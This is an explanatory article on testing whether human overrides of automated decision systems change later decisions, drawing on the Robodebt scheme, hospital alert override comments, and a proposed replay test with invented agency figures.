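# Testing whether human overrides change an AI system's later decisions

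## What does it mean for a human override to change an AI system?

An automated decision system takes the details of a case and produces a decision, such as granting a loan or refusing a benefit. Some of these systems use machine learning, which derives rules from past examples, and others follow rules that people wrote. Organisations often have staff handle the cases the software is likely to get wrong, an arrangement called "human in the loop". When a member of staff reverses the system's decision, the reversal usually goes into a log.

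Developers may use the log to change how the system decides the next case of the same kind. The log may also go unread, while the system repeats the same mistake every month and staff correct it each time. These situations can look alike from outside, because a system may change for other reasons even if its developers ignore the log. Few published studies have directly tested which of the two is happening in a given system. Most of the concepts for such a test come from related research, chiefly on systems that pass cases to people and on how training data shape a model.

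### The parts of the system

A hypothetical benefits agency screens 40,000 claims a month. A model estimates from each claimant's records whether the claim meets the conditions. A deferral rule picks out 2,000 claims for which the model's estimate is uncertain, and the system passes these to reviewers with a provisional recommendation to pay or refuse. The reviewers follow the recommendation on 1,400 claims and reverse it on 600. The system decides the other 38,000 claims alone. Each reversal goes into the log, and the agency's developers periodically run an update process that produces the next version.

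The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends much the same design in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It says a welfare eligibility system should alert a person to claims with unclear circumstances, such as when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, and hand over control when necessary.

A *deferral* occurs when the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. An *escalation* sends a case to someone with more authority or expertise. Either the system or a reviewer can start one, as when a reviewer passes a puzzling claim to a senior caseworker. An *override* occurs when a person replaces the system's decision or provisional recommendation with a different one. By these definitions, the agency has 2,000 deferrals a month but only 600 overrides. The *decision policy* is everything that determines later decisions: the model's weights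 (the numbers set by training), its rules, thresholds, prompts and stored memory, and the rule for when to defer.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a deferring system as a triplet (f, g, h), where f is the model, h is the human expert and g is the policy that determines which of them decides a given case. Usually g uses a score that estimates whether the person is more likely than the model to be right, and sends the case to the person if the score passes a threshold. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a procedure for learning f and g together from samples of the expert's decisions.

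The triplet has no log, update process, or provisional recommendation. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which introduced the term "learning to defer", the model either predicts or outputs PASS, and after a PASS the person decides. The person then has nothing to override unless somebody stores what the model would have predicted. The benefits agency does store this, so it can count its 600 reversals.

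### Who must act and who may act

The term "in the loop" covers two different roles a person can have in these systems. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by whether a decision would still be made if the person did nothing. If it wouldn't, the person is a "gate", as when a payment goes out only on their approval. If it would, but the person could have stopped or altered it, the person is a "switch", as when a payment goes out unless they veto it within an hour.

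The agency's reviewers are gates for the 2,000 deferred claims, since none of those claims gets a decision without them. A supervisor who can stop any of the other 38,000 decisions before it takes effect is a switch. The log contains a human response for every case that passes through a gate, whether the reviewer agreed with the system or overrode it. With a switch, a missing override may mean that the supervisor agreed or never looked. But as Baum and Laux point out, a person at a gate who must click "approve" on every case can do so without judging any of them.

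Neither position includes any power over later cases. Baum and Laux put that power in a separate category, which they call asynchronous, where somebody periodically reviews the system's operations and then adjusts parameters or triggers retraining. This is meant to change only future behaviour and cannot correct a decision that has already taken effect. In the benefits agency, the reviewer and the developer are different people, and only the log connects them.

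### A corrected case, a sound judgement and a changed system

Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a seasonal worker's claim, and a reviewer reverses the recommendation because last summer's wages are a poor guide to this winter's income. The claimant benefits by getting paid, whether or not the override changes the next version of the system.

Whether the reviewer was right is a separate question, and most evaluations of deferring systems focus on it. Palomba and colleagues define the effect of deferring a case as the correctness of the human decision minus the correctness of the model's prediction on the same case. If the reviewer is right and the model is wrong, the effect is 1; if both are right, it is 0. When the model's predictions on deferred cases are unavailable, they compare cases near the deferral threshold instead. The system stays fixed in both methods, so a high score is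 compatible with a model that makes the same errors for years.

*Uptake* is a change in the decision policy that would not have happened without the overrides and that alters later decisions. It can occur without the other two. For example, a reviewer may wrongly reverse a sound recommendation, and a model retrained on that override may then repeat the error on thousands of claims.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loop metaphor encourages the confusion. In robotics, a control loop has a return path that carries instructions back to the machine. The paper claims that deployed decision systems have no such path, because they run on a previously trained model and the person's contribution ends with the case. It advises anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" to ask whether the human takes part in learning or in decision-making. That is good advice,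 but the claim about deployed systems goes further than the paper's evidence, which is a conceptual argument and not a survey of how organisations update their systems. A return path can run outside the decision, for example through a developer who reads the log three months later and updates the system, so each system has to be checked for one.

### From the log to later decisions

An override passes through several stages before it affects anyone else's case, and it can stop at any of them. The table follows the seasonal worker's claim through these stages. A *case class* is a group of cases similar enough that an override in one is relevant to the others. Here, the class is claims from seasonal workers.

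| Stage | What has happened at the agency |
|---|---|
| Recorded | The log holds the claim, the recommendation and the reviewer's decision. |
| Read | A developer or an update script has opened the record. |
| Accepted | A developer, or an automatic filter, has treated the override as a valid reason for change. |
| Implemented | A new version exists whose weights, rules, thresholds, prompts or memory reflect it. |
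| Deployed | The new version handles live claims. |
| Visible in decisions | Other seasonal workers get decisions that they would not otherwise have got. |
| Still visible after later updates | The difference survives the versions that follow. |

Uptake requires what the sixth row describes. A model may be retrained on data that includes the override and still decide every seasonal claim as before, because a few reversals have little effect among years of older data. The last row concerns whether the change lasts, since an update in spring can undo a change made by an update in winter.

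The theory of feedback makes a distinction similar to the one between the top two rows. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "ML model feedback loop" only when the outcome of a decision goes into the data for retraining or validating the model. Recording outcomes without using them in this way does not create such a loop. The EDPS recommends feedback loops that link audit findings to system updates, in effect asking organisations to deliberately set up what the middle rows describe.

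Health policy research has used a similar ladder for decades. *Knowledge in process?*, which deals with the barriers between epidemiology and local health policy, describes the seven-stage "ladder of research utilization" that Knott and Wildavsky proposed in 1980, with implementation and impact at the top. A higher step on that ladder counts as better, whereas an agency has good reason to stop a mistaken override at "accepted". The article also describes "symbolic" use of research, which does not seem to fit anywhere on the ladder. An agency would make symbolic use of its log if it cited 600 overrides a month as proof of human control and changed nothing in response.

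### Routes a correction can take

Retraining is the most familiar way for an override to change an AI system. The developers add the overridden claims to the training data, with the reviewer's decision as the correct answer, and train the model again. Because this changes the model's weights, it can also change decisions on claims that no reviewer saw.

Changing a rule or threshold is narrower. The agency could write a rule that averages seasonal earnings over twelve months, or require a higher score before it refuses anyone. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes similar options in industrial inspection. Some earlier systems applied expert feedback through retraining, and another used it to move the decision threshold without changing the model's internal representation. The paper's own method edits the memory bank, the stored representation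 of what a normal item looks like, so that a quality engineer can correct a specific misclassified sample without retraining.

Systems built on language models can be changed with less effort, since text placed in a prompt or in stored memory can alter their output. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes software agents that run machine-learning experiments for recommendation systems. After an early version had tried and failed eight times to improve a model by tuning its optimizer, engineers listed failed directions in a blocklist headed "What Didn't Work" and pointed the agent towards other designs. Such interventions took effect on the next iteration while the agent kept running. Steering a research process differs from reversing a decision on a claim, but the same mechanism applies. Writing the note also implements and deploys the change at once, combining stages that the table lists separately.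 Whether the note causes the agent to choose differently is a separate question.

The least obvious way an override can change a system is by changing who decides a case while every recommendation stays the same. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system in which a large language model's rule for producing responses is fixed, but the system learns when to defer. It does this by learning how accurate the model is at each level of its stated confidence, using human feedback that arrives late and only on deferred cases. At the benefits agency, the equivalent would be a system that still recommends refusing seasonal workers' claims but now sends nearly all of them to a reviewer. This counts as uptake because the deferral rule is part of the decision policy, but a tester who examined only the recommendations would miss it.

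This route isn't available under some deferral rules. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of hybrid decision-making, distinguishes "learning to reject", where the designers set a penalty for abstaining in advance, from "learning to defer", where the model adapts to the human it works with. When the penalty is fixed, evidence about how well the reviewers do doesn't directly affect when the model abstains.

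### The causal question

Write P₀ for the current decision policy, L for the log of overrides and D for all the other data and changes that go into an update. The update process U turns these into the next version:

P₁ = U(P₀, D, L)

Now imagine that the developers had run the same update with the overrides left out:

Q₁ = U(P₀, D, ∅)

Uptake is a difference between P₁ and Q₁ that appears in the system's decisions. Comparing P₀ with P₁, before and after the update, measures the combined effect of everything that changed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agency's system paid 30% of seasonal workers' claims before an update and 60% after it. The update used the override log, but it also added a more current source of earnings data. If the update without the log would have raised the figure to 55%, then the overrides account for 5 points of the 30-point rise.

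Training data attribution, the study of how particular training examples shape a model, has used this comparison for some time. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats it as the ideal, which means removing a subset of the data, retraining under the same procedure and seeing what changes. *GUDA* (2026) does the same for groups of examples, which is closer to an override log than removing single examples. This literature covers trained models, but the definition extends naturally to rules, prompts and deferral thresholds because U can be any procedure that produces a new version, including a meeting at which developers rewrite a rule.

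"Without the overrides" is ambiguous. The developers could delete the 600 claims from the update, or keep them and replace the reviewer's decision with the system's original recommendation. These procedures produce different versions of Q₁ and answer different questions, because deleting the claims removes the information that they existed, while replacing the decisions removes only the information that a person disagreed. If D includes the payments database, it already contains the reviewers' decisions, so emptying the log does not remove them.

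Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that a claim about the influence of data is incomplete until it specifies the behaviour of interest, the intervention on the data and the training process that follows. They tested this by ranking training examples by influence in a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could accurately calculate the effect of each intervention. Removing an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings, as did some changes in the measure of behaviour. Approximation error could not explain these differences, because the rankings measured different things. The agency therefore needs to fix in advance which decisions count, what leaving out the log involves and how the update runs.

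Chance enters too. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which examples arrive, and Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, stress that the same dataset can therefore yield different models. One run with the log and one run without it could differ even if the overrides had no influence at all. The comparison has to be between the two ranges of versions that the update could produce, or at least between their averages. In symbols, if B is the behaviour of interest, here the share of seasonal claims that the system pays, the quantity is

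E[B(P₁)] − E[B(Q₁)]

where E is the average over the randomness in the update. *MAGIC* (2025) notes that an average of this kind describes what would happen if someone trained a new model, and does not describe one particular model that already exists. A manager deciding whether to keep paying for reviews may want the average. A claimant whom one specific version refused has more interest in that version, and for this purpose the two updates should share the same random choices, so that only the data differ. With a hand-written rule there is usually no randomness and the distinction disappears.

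### The version that nobody built

Statisticians describe this difficulty in terms of *potential outcomes*. Each unit has one outcome if it receives a treatment and another if it does not, and the causal effect is the difference between them. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* gives the example of a vaccine. A person either receives it or does not, so one of the two outcomes is never observed, and observational data cannot supply the effect for that individual. This is called the fundamental problem of causal inference. *The role of causal inference in health services research II* gives an example closer to a system update, a health programme that either goes ahead or does not, so nobody sees the readmissions that the same patients would have had in the other case.

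The treatment is including the override log in the update. Each later claim has a decision under P₁, the system updated with the log, and a decision under Q₁, the system updated without it. The agency deploys P₁ and sees its decision, but normally never sees the decision under Q₁ because it had no operational reason to build Q₁.

A doctor cannot both vaccinate and not vaccinate the same person, but if the agency has kept P₀, D and the update procedure, it can still build Q₁ and produce the missing outcome by running the same claim through both versions. This works best for a single update and for decisions on a fixed set of claims. It cannot show how people would have responded, such as whether a refused claimant would have appealed or applied again with better documents.

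Over several updates, the comparison becomes ambiguous. If the first update makes the system defer more seasonal claims, reviewers see more of them and the next log contains more overrides of that kind. The version without the original overrides could then receive its second update from the log the agency actually collected or from the log that version would have generated itself. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) studies this choice for systems that collect their own training data. Replaying the fixed log captures how an observation affected learning, but not how it changed what the system later encountered. Rege proves that the fixed log cannot in general recover the full effect, and constructs an example in which the two methods give effects with opposite signs. At the agency, an override could thus appear to have made the system more generous to seasonal workers if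 evaluators replay the stored logs, but less generous if they let each version gather its own.

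## Why are some overrides recorded and then ignored?

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually well-documented example of reversals that corrected individual cases without changing the method. The government started the scheme in 2015 to recover welfare payments from people who appeared to have under-declared their income, and abandoned its central method in November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later investigated how it had lasted so long. The scheme applied a fixed rule and did not learn from data, and the reversals came from a tribunal outside the department. It is therefore evidence about how organisations respond to reversals, not about how a model responds to training on them.

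### Robodebt and the tribunal

According to the overview chapter of the commission's report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services (DHS) obtained people's employer-reported earnings from the tax office. Unless a person supplied better information, the department spread the total evenly over the period of employment, which was often the whole financial year. If the average for a fortnight was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department raised a debt. But the law based entitlement on what the person actually earned in each fortnight. In an invented example, a person who earned A$26,000 from July to December and claimed benefit from January to June would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including the thirteen in which they earned nothing.

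Before the scheme, staff reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year by hand. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the new online system.

People could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review a debt. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, set one aside because averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He directed DHS to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a DHS lawyer then examined the ruling and found no error of law and no grounds for appeal.

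Carney ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The newspaper reports that the commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging, and 114 in which it accepted averaging in the circumstances. The commissioner found that the tribunal had not considered the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful in those 114 cases, so they were weak support for the method. Of the 545 rulings, 79% went against averaging. People who appeal are not a random sample, so this percentage can't be used to estimate how many debts were wrong overall. But Carney objected to the method itself, and his objection applied equally to people who never appealed.

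DHS obeyed the tribunal in each individual case by obtaining other evidence, but otherwise ignored the rulings. Although the law required the department to give "due regard" to relevant tribunal decisions, DHS considered itself free to reject their reasoning because some tribunal members had not adopted it.

If the department thought the rulings were mistaken, it could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier. *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (The New Daily, 2023) reported Carney's evidence to the commission that the department usually appealed quickly against rulings that affected major policy, but not against those on Robodebt. The one partial exception was an appeal against a ruling of 4 May 2018, but the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, discontinued it. According to earlier internal advice, the appeal would make the question of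 illegality public and undermine the "whole approach". The tribunal did not publish first-tier rulings, but an appeal would have made the reasoning public. Whatever the motive, not appealing made claimants and other tribunal members less likely to learn what Carney had decided.

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the robodebt scheme. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports her saying that a branch of 400 people could not read all of the 13,000 decisions that arrived each year, or about 33 per person. The volume could explain why one manager missed one ruling, but not why nobody grouped the rulings by the reason for them, which would have quickly revealed the problem with averaging. The commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions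 together or for raising significant ones with senior officers.

Bundy had not read the March 2017 ruling. The lawyers had read it and found no legal error, but the department still did not treat it as a reason to change the method.

### What ended the scheme

Two applications to the Federal Court in 2019 finally changed the government's position. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish that the applicant owed a debt. As it had done with the tribunal, DHS recalculated her debt to nil in the hope of ending the case. It also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November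 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged data. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

Averaging had stopped by 2020, after hundreds of reversals, but the sequence of events suggests that the court cases ended it. Someone who compared only 2016 with 2020 might credit the reversals instead. The tribunal's rulings had some indirect influence. In 2018, one of them and an article by Carney prompted DSS to seek outside legal advice, and the solicitors concluded in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. The court cases were much harder to handle one at a time, because a contested Federal Court judgment would have settled the method's legality in public, whereas a tribunal ruling settled one person's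 debt in private.

### Hospital alerts and the unread comments

At Partners HealthCare in Boston, errors in the electronic record system continued even though nobody appears to have wanted them to. The system displayed an alert when a patient's data met the conditions of a rule, such as taking the heart drug digoxin and having low potassium. Clinicians who disagreed could override the alert and type a reason.

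In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) investigated whether these reasons could reveal faulty rules. They collected the alerts that clinicians saw between May 2015 and March 2017. Of the 282 rules that produced at least one alert, 120 had attracted ten or more comments. The researchers randomly selected up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules, 4,868 in total, and a reviewer compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second reviewer then assessed the first reviewer's verdict on each rule.

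They classified 62 rules as broken because at least one alert had fired contrary to the rule's stated logic. Another 13 worked as written but had at least once left out an important fact that was in the patient's chart. Together these 75 made up 26.6% of all active rules. A single bad alert was enough to put a rule in either group, so this percentage doesn't measure how many alerts were wrong. The number of faulty rules by that standard could also be higher, because nobody investigated the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments.

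Clinicians often pointed directly to the fault in their comments. The potassium alert fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number, and clinicians wrote that the patient's potassium was normal. After the team that maintained the rules corrected the logic, the alert appeared 474 times a week, down from 977. Another clinician wrote "Cyclosporine is eye drops!" about a rule that required blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, without checking how they took it.

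The hospitals kept the comments for audit, and the system did not send them to the people who maintained the rules. Clinicians still wrote as if somebody would read their complaints. A student researcher noticed how angry some of them were while reviewing overrides for another purpose. Clinicians could report a fault through recognised channels such as the help desk, but they had to leave the alert and make a separate report, and they may have assumed that the comment was enough.

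The wording of clinicians' comments helped to identify faulty rules, but how often they commented did not. Aaron and colleagues tried three ways of ranking the 120 rules so that the faulty ones came first, scoring each on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking by the share of alerts that drew a comment scored 0.487 and put 8 faulty rules in the top 20, where a random selection would contain about 12. A list of words and punctuation that suggested frustration scored 0.723 and put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A simple text classifier trained on labelled comments scored 0.738 and put 17 there.

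Other logs give developers very little information about why staff disagreed with the alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined overrides in two Saudi hospitals. For 37.7% of overridden alerts, staff selected no reason from the menu, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override". They typed a reason in less than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

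### How a learning system loses a correction

The Boston hospitals could fix a rule once someone had read the comments. But when a system learns from data, a correction can be lost even if the developers intend to use it. The benefits agency example, whose figures are again invented, shows how this can happen. The mechanisms it illustrates follow from how training works, though the example doesn't show how often each one occurs in practice.

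The simplest possibility is that the agency has no process for updating the model. It may have bought the model under a contract that doesn't cover retraining, or it may avoid making new versions because each one needs fresh approval. Reviewers can then reverse 600 recommendations a month indefinitely, and the model will still make the same recommendations on the same facts. The override log may still be useful for audits or staff training.

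An agency that does retrain may leave the overrides out by accident. If its training script uses only a database of claims that the system decided alone, and reviewers record their decisions in separate casework software, the script will miss every override, because overrides occur only on claims that went to a person. A data-cleaning step can also remove overrides if it treats any disagreement between the recommendation and the final decision as a data-entry error and discards the record. Some filtering is sensible because reviewers make mistakes too, but this filter discards the records that could correct the model.

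Even if every override reaches the training data, the system's own past decisions may outnumber the overrides. The agency never learns the right answer for most claims, so the easiest label to use, meaning the answer the model learns to reproduce, is the decision on file. Suppose, as a simplified example, that seasonal workers file 1,000 claims a year and the system recommends refusing all of them. Reviewers see 50 and reverse 30. The training data then contain 970 refusals and 30 payments, so 97% of the labels match the system's original recommendation.

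A model that cannot distinguish the 30 claims from the rest will estimate a 3% chance that a seasonal claim deserves payment. If it pays only above 50%, it will refuse every seasonal claim again, although reviewers reversed most of the refusals they examined. The table shows the labels under several choices of training data.

| Training data for seasonal claims (invented) | Refuse | Pay | Share labelled "pay" |
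|---|---|---|---|
| One year, all claims | 970 | 30 | 3% |
| Ten years at the same rate, all claims | 9,700 | 300 | 3% |
| One year, with each override counted 33 times | 970 | 990 | 50.5% |
| One year, only claims that a reviewer saw | 20 | 30 | 60% |

Waiting doesn't help, because the old decisions accumulate as fast as the overrides. To bring the share above half, the developers would have to give each override the weight of 33 ordinary records:

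30w / (30w + 970) > 0.5, so w > 970/30 ≈ 32.3

Such a weight would also magnify any mistake the reviewers made. Training only on claims that a reviewer saw avoids this problem, but the system sends reviewers the claims it is least certain about, so the 60% may not hold for the 950 claims that nobody checked. Some of those 950 refusals were probably right, but they have the same label in the training data as the uncaught errors, and no choice of weights can separate the two.

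A more flexible model might find a detail that distinguishes the 30 claims, such as a letter from an employer. If the reviewers paid the claims because of that detail, the model has learned something useful. But if the detail is a coincidence, the model may reproduce those 30 decisions and continue to refuse claims from other seasonal workers in the same position.

A later update can also erase a correction that worked. Suppose one team uses the override log to adjust the agency's model in spring, and in autumn another team builds a replacement from the original archive, which does not include the log. The correction disappears although nobody decided to remove it. A change in the data can also disable a hand-written rule. If the agency sends every claim with a certain occupation code to a reviewer, and the payroll data switch to new codes, the rule stops applying without an error message.

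The closest evidence comes from hospitals, although it concerns fixed rules that stopped working, not corrections to a learning model. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman et al., 2016) found that faults in alerts were widespread and often long-lasting. Common causes included software upgrades, changes to codes, and staff disabling or editing a rule by mistake. The hardest faults to detect were alerts that failed to appear. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai et al., 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems. An override log is little help in detecting a missing alert, because clinicians have nothing to override.

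### Procedures detached from practice

These technical causes do not explain Robodebt, because the department was able to stop relying solely on averaging once the government decided it should. John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) offers another explanation, from organisational sociology. It argues that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders regard them as proper, even when the procedures do little for the work. If following the procedures closely would disrupt the work, the organisation keeps them separate from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The organisation avoids inspecting its own activities closely, and its members assume that everyone is acting in good faith. An agency that keeps an override log for appearances would be an example.

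Much of Robodebt fits this pattern. The departments' written arrangements required DHS to refer tribunal decisions to DSS if they involved a significant legal error or policy issue. The commission concluded that the rulings against averaging met those criteria and that DHS should have referred them. The departments also avoided documents that would have forced them to address the problem. The government left the solicitors' 2018 advice in draft and never took receipt of a critical report by PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy it had engaged to help with the scheme.

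But decoupling describes the gap between review and practice better than it explains why the gap lasted. The government had an obvious reason to keep the scheme going, because the budget package that contained it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme. Some of those involved also acted in bad faith. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 while the proposal for a Cabinet committee was being prepared. The other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. The deception of the Ombudsman mattered because he went on to report that the scheme's rules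 reflected the law, and ministers cited his report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Decoupling explains the hospital case less well. The hospitals did collect comments for a formal purpose, and nobody acted on the contents. But nobody had an evident interest in keeping the broken alerts, and when the researchers investigated the comments, the maintenance team corrected rules. The hospitals then began sending that team a daily email with every comment from the previous 24 hours, with the angry ones highlighted. The earlier lack of a route from the comment box to the team is enough to explain the neglect. This explanation calls for some caution because Aaron and colleagues worked for the organisation they studied, and a hospital that had resisted such findings might never have published them.

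The two cases suggest that we can tell a missing connection from a protected one by showing the ignored overrides to the people who can change the system and seeing what they do. In Boston they made repairs, while in Australia DHS lawyers had the March 2017 ruling and averaging continued for another two and a half years.

Which remedies are likely to work depends on whether officials don't know what reviewers are deciding, or know and prefer to carry on. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended systems to identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* urges all agencies whose decisions tribunals can review to learn from the results. These measures would help in the first case but do less in the second, where the commission's proposal to publish significant first-tier decisions seems more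 promising. If Carney's ruling had been public in March 2017, other people with averaged debts could have cited it in their own appeals.

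## How can one measure whether later decisions have changed?

The figures an organisation usually already has about its override log can suggest progress even if the system ignores every override. For example, the benefits agency, whose numbers are again invented, could report that reviewers logged 600 overrides last month, that developers closed 550 of the resulting tickets, and that reviewers now reverse 20% of the recommendations they see, down from 30%.

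### Figures that mislead

The number of overrides logged measures how often reviewers disagreed with the system, not what happened afterwards. Counting closed tickets has a similar problem, because staff may close a ticket by marking the complaint as a duplicate or correcting only that claimant's payment. Australia's Department of Human Services would have done well on this measure because it recalculated individual debts after the tribunal's rulings, even though it continued averaging incomes.

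The override rate (overrides divided by deferrals) can go down, which makes it seem more informative, but it depends on which claims the system defers and how closely reviewers examine them, as well as on the quality of the recommendations.

| What happened (invented) | Deferrals | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| The system also defers 1,000 easy claims | 3,000 | 600 | 20% |
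| Reviewers stop making a third of their objections | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| The system learns to decide 1,000 of the deferred claims correctly by itself | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

In the second row, the agency has hired more reviewers and set the system to defer more claims to them. The reviewers agree with the recommendation on all 1,000 extra claims, so every claimant gets the same decision as before, but the override rate falls by a third. The system has learned from its reviewers only in the last row, where the rate rises because the claims that still reach a person are the hard ones.

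Research on human oversight offers little help in measuring whether later decisions have changed. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) summarises a 2025 seminar where specialists from several disciplines discussed how to tell whether oversight works. Its list of measures includes whether people detect and override wrong outputs, whether they follow the oversight protocol, and how the arrangement performs in the long term. An agency could do well on the first two for years with a system that never changes. Long-term performance might reflect changes in the system's decisions caused by overrides, but it might also reflect anything else that affects results.

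### Reviewers who stop objecting

There is decent evidence that reviewers become more lenient over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI coding agents, made over seven months by 400 people who had each completed at least ten. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. If the benefits agency saw its override rate halve like this, it might conclude that the system had improved, when its reviewers may have become more lenient.

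Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code also fell, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The people whose approval rate rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and all four main agents were updated that year. Better code would also attract fewer comments, so the fall in commenting doesn't show which explanation is right.

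The override rate can also be low from the start. Poland's employment offices once used software that sorted unemployed people into groups, and clerks could refuse the result. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they rarely did so (in just under 1 in 100 cases), mostly because they lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors. A rate per reviewed case also excludes decisions that nobody reviews. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, people give Anthropic's coding agent more autonomy as they gain experience with it, and even new users approve all of its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions.

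It is less clear whether reviewers give up *because* their overrides change nothing. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that workers replied more slowly and sent fewer messages when an algorithm called them into a chat with an upset customer than they did in other escalated chats. The paper relates this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying once they expect their efforts to fail. But the workers saw the individual chat as hopeless, not the prospect of improving the software. *Feedback by Design* (2026) comes closer, finding that users stopped trying to correct a chatbot when it kept going off topic. That happened within single conversations, however, and neither study tested whether staff give up after months of overrides that change nothing, though that would be understandable.

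To check for disengagement, the agency can have a second reviewer, who doesn't see the first answer, reassess a random sample of claims on which reviewers agreed with the system. If the second reviewer objects much more often, the low override rate reflects the reviewers' disengagement rather than the system's accuracy.

### The replay test

The override rate is hard to interpret because the claims and the reviewers' habits change along with the system. A replay test keeps the claims and the reviewers' decisions fixed, so that only the version of the system differs. The fixed set of past overridden cases is the *replay set*. The agency would proceed as follows:

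1. Draw 400 overridden claims at random from the log. Store each one with exactly the information the system had when it made its recommendation, along with the reviewer's decision.
2. Run the old version on the stored claims. It should reproduce the recommendations in the log. If it doesn't, either the stored information is incomplete or the system's output varies from run to run.
3. Run the new version on the same stored claims.
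4. If the output varies, run both versions several times on every claim and average the results.
5. Count how often each version gives the reviewer's decision.

Testers need to store each claimant's file as it was before the review, because today's file may include the payment that the reviewer approved. A system that reads today's file could then agree with the reviewer just by finding that payment.

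Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *TactiNavi*, show how to measure such changes in a language model. Their system coaches players of a commercial game, and its engineers had revised it twice. The researchers replayed 360 logged replies through all three versions, keeping the player's request, the conversation, the game state and the results of any calculations as originally recorded. Only the coach's knowledge and its rules for writing replies differed, and each version wrote every reply twice. The researchers also checked that the rules and knowledge in the log matched their stored copy of the version running at the time. The engineers had revised the coach in response to failures and players' complaints, not to reviewers who could reverse its advice, so the method is more likely to apply to overrides than the results are.

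Freezing the inputs also limits what a replay can detect. If the agency's update brought in a better source of earnings data, the stored claims still contain the old figures, so the test shows only how the new version treats old data. This is useful for studying overrides, but an agency that wants the combined effect of the update would have to run the new version again with the new earnings figures.

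The repeated runs in step 4 matter a good deal for systems built on language models. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replays failed tasks by software agents, replacing one step with a proposed correction and letting the agent continue from there. In one task, the agent had failed to send a proper email about a late delivery. With a corrected email, it succeeded in all five continuations. As a placebo, the researchers also let the agent continue from the same step without help, and it succeeded in one of five. Someone who ran the placebo only once might have seen it succeed and concluded that the correction was unnecessary.

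Suppose the agency's old version repeats its original recommendation on all 400 claims, and so never agrees with the reviewer. The new version gives the reviewer's decision on 120 of them, or 30%.

### Cases that no reviewer corrected

The new version could have reached 30% by memorising 120 claims. If it was trained on those claims, it may reproduce the reviewers' answers and still treat the next seasonal worker exactly as before. So the agency also needs *neighbour cases*, which are fresh claims from the same case class, chosen regardless of whether the system got them right. It should draw them at random from recent claims by seasonal workers, including the large majority that the system decides alone.

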